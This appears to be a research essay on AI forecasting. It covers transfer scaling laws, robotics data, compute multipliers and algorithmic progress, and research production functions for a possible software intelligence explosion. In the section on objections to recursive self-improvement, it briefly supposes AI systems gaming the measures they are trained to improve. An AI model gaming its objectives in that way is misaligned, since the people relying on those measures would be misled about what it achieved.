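Hernandez and colleagues didn't vary the amount of pretraining, so their equation does not tell us whether enough of it would make task data unnecessary. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, studied this with 15 snapshots of one 2.8-billion-parameter model, taken at different points in its pretraining. Barnett fine-tuned the snapshots on different amounts of data from five sources, in 750 runs, and fitted

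loss = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The exponents differ from those in Hernandez's equation. As pretraining continues, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and leaves G, the transfer gap. More pretraining cannot reduce G, but more fine-tuning data can reduce its effect on the loss.

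| Fine-tuning data | G | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia of fictional people | 2.57 | 0.123 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.126 | 1.37 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 | 0.159 | 1.37 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 0.228 | 2.68 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.76 |

Pretraining alone could remove nearly all the avoidable loss on the mathematics papers. GPT-3.5 generated the encyclopedia, which describes an invented world, so no amount of real text would teach a model its facts. Even after unlimited pretraining, halving the remaining avoidable loss on the encyclopedia would take about 280 times as much fine-tuning data.

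G reflects more than how different two kinds of data are. The cat genome has a small gap although it is nothing like English. Barnett attributes this to the genome having little structure that a model could learn, as its high E suggests. Enron's emails have a larger gap than the mathematics papers, even though the emails were in the pretraining data and the papers almost certainly weren't. The values also depend on extrapolating one fairly small model's results to infinite pretraining. Barnett did not test other sizes, but suspects that the gap shrinks as models grow, which would fit Hernandez's results.

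### Mathematicians before robots?

Barnett's earlier argument that first-rate AI mathematicians could arrive long before reliable robots depends on how much less training data exists for robotics than for language. Language is complicated, but models learned it from the huge amount of text already on the internet, and robots have no comparable record of physical actions. If video and simulation cannot make up for this shortage, AI's effect on the economy could be delayed too, since very rapid growth may require machines that do physical work.

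OpenAI's recent models have produced groundbreaking results in mathematics, while robotics companies are still assembling their training data. There is therefore already some lag between AI progress in mathematics and in robotics, and it is unclear how long it will last.

Robotics companies are training on video of people, hoping that the skills will transfer to robots. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes one company that reported training on more than a million hours of such video, and a separate system whose developers turned about 1,900 hours of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours of data in a robot's format. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) reports that the start-up Mecka AI recruits ordinary people to wear sensors and record themselves making coffee or repairing appliances, then sells the processed movement data to makers of humanoid robots.

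A million hours of video is small by the standards of language models. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as about 30 tokens, so a million hours is equivalent to 108 billion tokens, while language models train on tens of trillions. A million hours is also less than 0.01% of the video that they estimate is on the web, so the supply of video is probably not the limit. Lorica stresses that turning human experience into something a robot can use takes substantial machinery.

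These figures describe how much data was used, but they don't measure transfer, which here means how much real robot data the video replaced. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robotics will follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards. That's plausible, but it assumes that skills learned in simulation carry over to real machines, which roboticists have long found difficult to achieve.

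Forethought argues that the lag could be short even if trained models transfer badly. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both. If AI researchers, human or artificial, find an algorithm that learns from as few examples as people do, robots will need far less data. For each job, 1,000 people wearing cameras could record about 300 years of experience in four months. Nobody has yet demonstrated such an algorithm, so the argument supports a wide range of possible lags more than a short one.

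### From checkable tasks to other work

The same question arises within mental work, where reinforcement learning on mathematics and code may or may not also improve judgement and writing. The more it does, the better progress on benchmarks with checkable answers reflects general progress.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of mathematics training on other tasks depended on the training method. Two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model were trained on mathematics alone, one by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. The average mathematics score rose from 28 to 50 for the imitation-trained version and to 54 for the reinforcement-trained version. On tasks such as answering conversational questions and following instructions, the imitation-trained version fell from 46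 to 21, while the reinforcement-trained version rose to 53.

The reinforcement-trained model also gained about 21 points on other reasoning tasks, but the gain falls to 9.5 points without one planning test, on which its score rose from 11 to 65. Both imitation-trained versions made a similar jump on that test, so the original model may have failed it partly for simple reasons such as the format of its answers.

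Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared reinforcement learning on mathematics with reinforcement learning on open-ended conversation, where another model scored the answers according to human preferences. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model 5,000 prompts of either kind:

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
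| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics improved code as much as training on conversation did, but it improved conversation less than half as much. More checkable data probably wouldn't close the gap, since a model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, from many fields, scored 30.3 on conversation.

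Training on mathematics also transferred best in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which compared mathematics, code, database queries and general questions. It improved results in all three other domains, while training on those domains left mathematics results unchanged or slightly worse.

Evidence from industry is less encouraging. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but that training on them transfers less well to other abilities, and demand is growing for tasks in office software, such as filing expense reports. Developers would have little reason to buy office tasks if training on mathematics and code taught the same skills. Forethought also considers generalisation from reinforcement learning fairly limited.

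These findings may be compatible. The experiments used small models with little or no previous reinforcement learning, and Yin and colleagues found that most of the gains in mathematics and code came from the first 1,000 prompts. The first round of training may improve reasoning in general, while later rounds teach skills more specific to the tasks. If so, leading developers have already had most of the broad benefit, and benchmark scores in mathematics and code will increasingly overstate progress in other areas.

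### Measurements that would settle it

For robots, researchers could repeat Barnett's experiment with video and simulation as the pretraining data and hours of real robot operation as the fine-tuning data. They would need models of several sizes, because the most important unknown is whether the transfer gap shrinks as models grow. If it shrinks steadily, larger models could make up for scarce robot data. If it stays the same, the pace of progress will depend on how quickly companies can collect robot data. Researchers should also measure how often a robot completes household tasks in homes it has never seen, since a lower loss does not guarantee a working robot. Barnett's 750 fine-tuning runs used only about 5 × 10^16 operations because the pretrained snapshots already existed, but a robotics version would need far more.

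For mental work, researchers could apply Hernandez's unit to reinforcement learning. They would train a leading model on increasing amounts of mathematics and code, test it in a field where human experts have to judge the work, such as accounting, and measure how many training tasks from that field would produce the same improvement. If a million coding tasks improved the model's accounting as much as 10,000 accounting tasks would, a developer could buy the accounting tasks instead for $2 million to $20 million at current prices, and weak transfer would hardly delay the automation of accounting. If good accounting tasks proved much harder to build than coding tasks, the delay could be long.

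## Measuring algorithmic progress

Forecasters can count operations and tokens, but a better training method has no natural unit, so they measure it by the compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the compute, its compute multiplier is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the multipliers accumulated so far.

In the earlier example, a developer combines this method's threefold gain with four times the hardware, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. Because the gains multiply, researchers divide the credit using logarithms. The logarithm of 3 is 44% of the logarithm of 12, so the method accounts for 44% of the improvement and the hardware for 56%.

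Growth in these multipliers is usually called algorithmic progress, which is slightly misleading because most estimates also include improvements in training data.

### Fixing the result or fixing the compute

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to track how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same result. A government needs this figure to judge how soon a small company could reproduce today's best model. The alternative is to track how much results improve when compute is held fixed. This measure matters more for predicting what the best models will do.

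If a method helps equally at every scale, its compute multiplier and its gain at fixed compute can each be calculated from the other. For example, if ten times the compute adds 10 points on a capability index, a method with a multiplier of 3 adds 4.8 points at fixed compute, because the base-10 logarithm of 3 is about 0.48.

Distillation breaks this link. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of the larger BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. The apparent multiplier of more than 30 leaves out the compute needed to train BERT first. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, but does far less to help a developer surpass it.

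### Estimates of the yearly rate

The early estimates come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI re-implemented published image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu returned to ImageNet in 2022 and fitted scaling laws, equations that relate performance to the resources used in training. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year. Over seven years that comes to about 650-fold, far more than the 44-fold reduction Hernandez and Brown found. Part of the difference may be that AlexNet's accuracy, their target, was easy to reach by 2019, so they would have missed methods that help mainly with more accurate models.

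In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied scaling laws to hundreds of language models. Their equation predicts a model's error from its parameter count, amount of training data and date. They assumed that methods improve at a constant exponential rate, and found that the compute needed for a given result fell about threefold a year. Using updated data, Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

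*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaced prediction error with a capability score fitted from many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues then estimated how much of the rise in scores came from extra training compute and attributed the rest to better software. Their main estimate was that the compute needed for the same capability fell sixfold each year, with intervals running from twofold to 50-fold across model families. Two other analyses of the data gave central estimates of tenfold and 20-fold.

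MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest range of estimates, 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, picks a capability level, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and draws a line through those models.

A line like this can depend on very few points. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result, because their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks like a great advance by comparison. The author replied that the compute needed still fell 16-fold to 26-fold a year at capability levels that didn't involve those models. This answers much of the objection, but the method is still fragile.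 In an extreme case described by Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

| Estimate | Result held fixed | Period | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Performance on ImageNet | 2012–2022 | 2.5× |
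| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Score fitted from many benchmarks | to 2025 | 6× |
| MIRI | Artificial Analysis's benchmark score | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

Later studies in the table report higher figures partly because they count more sources of progress. Benchmark scores include at least some of the gains from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, while text-prediction error excludes them. Distilled models make catching up appear to take less compute than it does, since researchers usually omit the larger model's compute. Progress may also have accelerated, but we can't tell from these studies because both the measure and the period differ between them.

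Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, some of the effect of those methods would be wrongly attributed to compute. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of errors like this, the true growth rate could be as low as one ninth of the published one. Epoch AI's essay, whose author worked on the Ho and Besiroglu paper, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

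Even so, a rate of several-fold a year is plausible. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This simple comparison implies an improvement of twofold to fivefold a year. The essay's best guess, which includes later training stages, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. Over three years, that interval compounds to between 8-fold and 125,000-fold, so this input alone can dominate the uncertainty in a forecast of effective compute.

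### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates summarise a year's progress with one multiplier. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, present evidence that the largest gains vary with the scale of training. They treat the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C), where training with the new method on C/f(C) operations matches training with the old method on C. The gain is scale-independent if f(C) is constant. Otherwise, the factor by which the new method reduces compute can only be given for a run of a specified size.

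Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimated rate of progress for language models implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues first tried to reconstruct this gain from individual changes. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss.

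Most changes gave less than a twofold gain, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the network, brought the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than the gain to be explained.

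The missing gains might appear only in larger runs, so the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at sizes from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory, while a transformer can draw directly on any earlier token. The transformers' loss fell faster as compute increased. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the scale of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77. A transformer built from older components improved with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one, so the smaller changes seem to help about equally at any size.

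The other scale-dependent gain comes from changing how developers split compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues' later rule, known as Chinchilla after the model they trained, increases both in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The two rules need about the same compute for the same performance at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but diverge at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the compute saved by switching to Chinchilla, without new training runs. They assumed that developers had followed Kaplan's advice, which is uncertain for many models.

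They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other methods counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The first two rows make up the 88% that the paper attributes to scale-dependent innovations. The total of 3,360-fold is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000-fold, perhaps because of data or many small improvements that the study left out. Over eleven years, the yearly rates are closer, at 2.1-fold and 2.5-fold.

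### No single multiplier

If both networks' losses follow power laws with different exponents, the multiplier is a power of compute. In an example from the paper, training compute grows about fourfold a year and the advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows 63% a year. At these rates, a thousandfold increase in compute would make the advantage about eleven times larger without any new inventions.

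The same models have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, so measured progress against that baseline is zero. Neither figure is wrong, but the choice of baseline determines whether the growing advantage over the LSTM is credited to algorithms (with the LSTM as the baseline) or to compute (with the transformer).

The choice affects even the example of four times the hardware and a method that needs a third of the compute. If the method's compute multiplier rises from 3 to 4 at the larger scale, effective compute grows sixteenfold instead of twelvefold, and part of the apparent software improvement depends on having the extra hardware.

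Scale dependence also makes algorithmic progress slower for anyone whose compute is not growing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to a decade of hardware progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper to estimate that, between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did, but about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the progress at fixed compute came from the switch to transformers.

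The finding that large gains grow with scale is better supported than the 88% figure. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and have hardly studied how to scale LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the multipliers changed, but the two innovations still accounted for most of the gains. Correcting the estimate for mixture-of-experts would raise the total share of scale-dependent methods. The paper counts it as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain rises with compute. One puts it at sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP, and the other at 20-fold at 10^20.

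Developers can avoid most of the baseline problem by comparing each year's methods with the previous year's. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the yearly multiplier is 3.3. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company uses the 2026 methods to train a model on only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the multiplier is 2.5.

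Davidson guesses that rumours of "10x/year efficiency gains" at AI companies come from the first calculation. If so, growing compute inflates the reported gains only modestly. This seems reasonable for comparisons a year apart, but only the companies have the results needed to check it.

### Kaplan's claim about recent progress

According to 机器之心, Kaplan, by then at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in the past few years, so total training compute was a far worse guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said many recent gains came from better algorithms as well as from more compute.

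Kaplan's claim is mostly compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion, although the two sound like opposites. Kaplan's claim is about how much of the improvement came from methods, while the paper is about how much compute those methods need before they produce large gains. A transformer can be responsible for most of the improvement over an LSTM and still need a very large training run to achieve it.

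A rough calculation supports Kaplan. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. A leading 2026 model that used just under 10^26 FLOP would have had at most five times as much compute. If algorithms improved sixfold a year for three years, they contributed a factor of 216, or 77% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale. Even at threefold a year, their share is 67%. For the period to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues quote estimates of about seven orders of magnitude from compute and a little over four from algorithms, which puts the share from algorithms below 40%. So algorithms may have come to dominate largely because compute per model grew more slowly. The calculation compares models from different companies, and it would overstate the role of algorithms if the later model had been distilled from a larger one.

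Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, but McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs barely grow. If Anthropic's models kept improving while its training runs stayed the same size, the improvement would have to come from new methods, including methods that already gave large gains at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP when researchers found them.

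Anthropic's loss curve shows that pretraining improved quickly. The loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model that November. But larger training runs may explain part of this improvement. According to a comment on backslashN's post, Mythos and Fable could have exceeded 10^26 operations. If Anthropic published each model's training compute beside its loss, outsiders could separate algorithmic progress from the effect of larger runs. Anthropic's experience may also be unusual, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

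Research compute can also grow while the size of training runs stays fixed. Anthropic's compute spending has grown enormously, and its researchers could have used the extra hardware to test methods and generate data. Kaplan's statement is therefore good evidence that capabilities can rise quickly without much larger training runs, but weak evidence about what would happen if a developer's total compute stopped growing.

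### Better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but Epoch AI notes that their designs don't look different enough to explain such a gap. Better training data probably explains a good part of the gap.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of data from that of everything else. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, because a model tends to predict text like its own training data best. Newer data reduced the compute needed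 by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could have had either without the other.

Together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is well below the sixfold estimate, as we would expect if many gains appear only in larger runs, though Patel and Han also left out reinforcement learning.

Patel and Han's split between data and recipes may not hold for leading models. Careful filtering helps a small model greatly because it has little capacity to waste on bad text. A large model can absorb far more, and aggressive filtering may leave too little text to train on without many repeats. Forethought cites a study claiming that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. Patel and Han also think their test undervalues improvements to the model, many of which stop very large runs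 from breaking down. Their runs at 10^19 FLOP were not at risk of this, so such an improvement scores close to zero even if every frontier model needs it.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

A multiplier based on pretraining loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. Using benchmark scores instead, Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that moving from ordinary to reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests as much as increasing pretraining compute about tenfold. An earlier study by Davidson and colleagues estimated that individual techniques applied after pretraining were equivalent to a 5-fold to 30-fold increase.

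These are one-off gains. Nobody outside the companies can turn them into a reliable yearly rate, because developers publish little about how much compute they use after pretraining. Anthropic once gave an informal figure of threefold a year without explaining it.

Reinforcement learning may also be scale-dependent. A model has to succeed some of the time before training can reward success, and small models level off much earlier than large ones. Forethought considers strong scale dependence likely but says no study has measured it cleanly. A clean study would have to control for all earlier stages of training and include a good test of how well the learned skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

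The usual multiplier doesn't count the extra compute that reasoning models use when they run. These models often do better by generating more text before they answer, which saves compute in training but uses more for each answer. A method that cuts training compute to a tenth but makes each answer take ten times as much would reduce total compute for a laboratory with a few hard problems, and might increase it for a company serving millions of people.

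*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes between models that benefit from extra thinking only up to the most they used on a task during training and models that keep improving beyond that point. Models that keep improving have no single capability score to use in estimating algorithmic progress, so researchers would have to fix the compute allowed per answer as well as the training compute. Comparisons that allow little compute per answer could give quite a different rate of progress from those that allow a lot.

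### From one benchmark to another

A multiplier measured on one task may be wrong for another. Researchers can raise ImageNet scores with a better general-purpose optimiser, which helps across the field, or by preparing ImageNet's images better, which helps with little else. An ImageNet estimate counts both equally. Estimates for language models have the same problem when developers train for popular benchmarks. Epoch AI's essay treats this as a reason to be more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, but only slightly, because models generalise to some extent.

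When reasoning models arrived, progress sped up on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, but not on WeirdML. Developers had introduced heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer within the same few months, so forecasters cannot tell from the trends how much each contributed. A forecaster who applied a multiplier from mathematics scores in that period to WeirdML would have wrongly predicted an acceleration.

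## Whether AI research can speed itself up

AI systems now do a growing part of the research that produces better algorithms. Whether this makes progress accelerate depends on how researchers find those algorithms, a question Barnett raises. They may do it mainly by thinking hard, or mainly by running many experiments and keeping the few that work. AI could greatly increase a laboratory's capacity for thinking within months, but it could not supply new chips for experiments nearly as fast.

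### The research production function

Both possibilities fit into one equation, a research production function, which links research inputs to the rate of progress. This version adapts a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = c × A^(−b) × ( L^a × E^(1−a) )^k

A is software efficiency, meaning the accumulated compute multipliers. L is research labour, E is the compute available for experiments, and c is a constant that sets the scale. The expression in brackets combines labour and experiments into research effort, and a is labour's weight in it, from 0 (pure trial and error) to 1 (pure thinking). Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model of a compute slowdown corresponds to a = 0.

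The exponent k describes how much extra effort helps. Economists usually expect it to be below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If k is 0.7, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 62%. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, the same effort yields half the growth rate once software is four times as efficient.

Now suppose that AI can do everything human researchers do, and that the laboratory gets no new hardware. E stays fixed. Doubling A halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, so the same chips can run twice as many of them, and L grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes

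growth rate of A ∝ A^(−b) × A^(ak) = A^(ak − b)

Growth speeds up as software improves if ak/b is above 1. Below 1, each improvement adds too few researchers to make up for new ideas being harder to find, and growth fades.

With k = 0.7 and b = 0.5, k/b is 1.4. If only labour counts, ak/b is also 1.4, and each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If labour and experiments have equal weight, ak/b is 0.7, and each doubling takes 11% longer. Doublings get faster only if labour's weight, a, is above about 71%.

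### A million researchers and no new chips

If a laboratory replaced 2,000 human researchers with tireless AI researchers of equal skill, a million would be a modest estimate of how many it could run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. Models produce about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI would use none of its capacity to serve customers.

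The difficulty is running experiments, because more researchers would have to share the same chips. Epoch AI put OpenAI's fleet at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of those ran experiments, 2,000 human researchers would have 425 each, while a million AI researchers would have less than one each. The AI researchers could still read every log, catch bugs before a run starts and think for the equivalent of months about which experiment to try next. How much this would speed up progress depends on a, which sets the relative weights of labour and experiments. With k at 0.7, 500 times the labour makes progress nearly 80 times faster if only labour counts, about 9 times faster if the weights are equal, and no faster if only experiments count.

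With equal weights, the feedback then fades, but progress starts at nine times the normal speed and takes a while to slow down. If software efficiency had been doubling every 4.5 months, a thousandfold gain would have taken 45 months at the old pace, while the million researchers would achieve it in about nine. So a value of ak/b below 1 rules out self-feeding acceleration, but not a large burst of progress.

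These numbers illustrate the equation and are not a forecast. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that economists built this kind of model for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year. The model doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel, so infinite labour would produce infinite progress instantly. Real experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

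The equation also includes the number of researchers but not their ability. Ho and Whitfill remark that endless copies of GPT-2 would achieve little. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the process in such models an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter whenever that was more effective.

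### Can AI do all the research?

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that a software intelligence explosion, which needs no extra hardware, is plausible. The argument needs four premises:

1. AI can do all the research.
2. Ideas do not get harder to find too fast.
3. Experiment compute is not a hard limit.
4. Retraining does not cause long delays.

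The usual objection to the first is that some tasks will be hard to automate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research tasks as complements, meaning that more of one cannot easily make up for less of another. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, and nothing can replace that tenth, research becomes at most ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. A tenfold speedup would still be extraordinary, but the feedback would stop there because the scarce labour would no longer grow with A.

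Deciding what to aim at may be the tenth of AI research that is hard to automate. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them. Patel replies that AI research already has many hard measures, such as loss on unseen text, the number of open mathematics problems solved, and the speed at which a system masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements found on narrow measures have also tended to help with other tasks. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it turned out to work well on many other tasks.

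That reply works well for learning algorithms but less well for the measures themselves, because METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Data could be another obstacle. Ho and Whitfill wrote that they would consider an explosion less likely if most software progress came from better data. In later experiments, Patel and Han attributed more of the improvement in pretraining to data than to new model designs. Patel doesn't think this helps the sceptics, because the better data came mainly from improved filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers did that work without expertise in other fields, so AI systems could presumably do it too. This argument is reasonable for pretraining, but it doesn't cover fields such as biology, where the data have to come from slow experiments in the physical world.

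Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow down the rest.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, because people find the easier ideas first. The counterargument is that an AI workforce would also grow, so the outcome depends on whether it grows faster than the number of researchers needed.

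Ho and Whitfill estimated k/b, which they call the returns to research, in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared it with estimates of software progress. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models was 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for the other two fields extended down to 0.7 and 0.4. An earlier survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho also did not settle whether returns exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, report that the survey found this possible, on imperfect and mixed evidence.

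Chan and colleagues turned the three central estimates into a timetable. The averages are 1.40 for k and 1.01 for b. If only labour matters, each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

The timetable is less certain than the ratio. The ratio determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the gap between ak and b. A k of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas Whitfill and Wu, like Ord, assume that k is at most 1. With k at 0.7 and b at 0.5, the ratio is almost the same, but the tenfold acceleration takes about 31 months.

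The ratio has problems too. Paper counts miss ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came to language models from computer vision. All the estimates come from years in which compute grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to research may have depended on bigger computers. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias the estimates upwards. The estimates leave out progress after pretraining, which biases them downwards. They also measure how efficiently developers train models, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently the models run.

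### Whether experiments set a hard limit

The 17-month timetable sets a, the weight on labour, at 1. To get a more realistic value, Ho and Whitfill use the standard economic result that an input's weight in a competitive market equals its share of spending. They guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending, which leaves about a third for labour. Multiplying by a third reduces even their highest central estimate from 1.9 to about 0.6.

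They also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. If software has been improving at a steady rate, k/b must equal the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, both in logarithms. They estimated that after ChatGPT's release OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency grew threefold. Applying their formula to several weights and rates of progress gives these values of ak/b:

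| Labour's weight (a) | Software improves 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 2.11 | 2.71 |
| 2/3 | 0.73 | 1.19 | 1.54 |
| 1/2 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

All three rates of progress are within the range of published estimates, and half the cells are above 1. We cannot determine from the growth figures which row is right, because staff and compute rose together throughout the period. Separating their effects would require data from years when only one of them grew, and the leading companies have had none.

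The equation also assumes that enough labour can always make up for missing experiments. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the equation above. If σ is greater than 1, labour can eventually replace experiments, and acceleration requires only that k/b exceed 1. If σ is less than 1, no amount of labour can raise research effort above a certain ceiling. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have set one off by themselves.

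Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that, at a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. If labour and experiments start with equal weights, a σ of 0.5 lowers the ceiling to 2.

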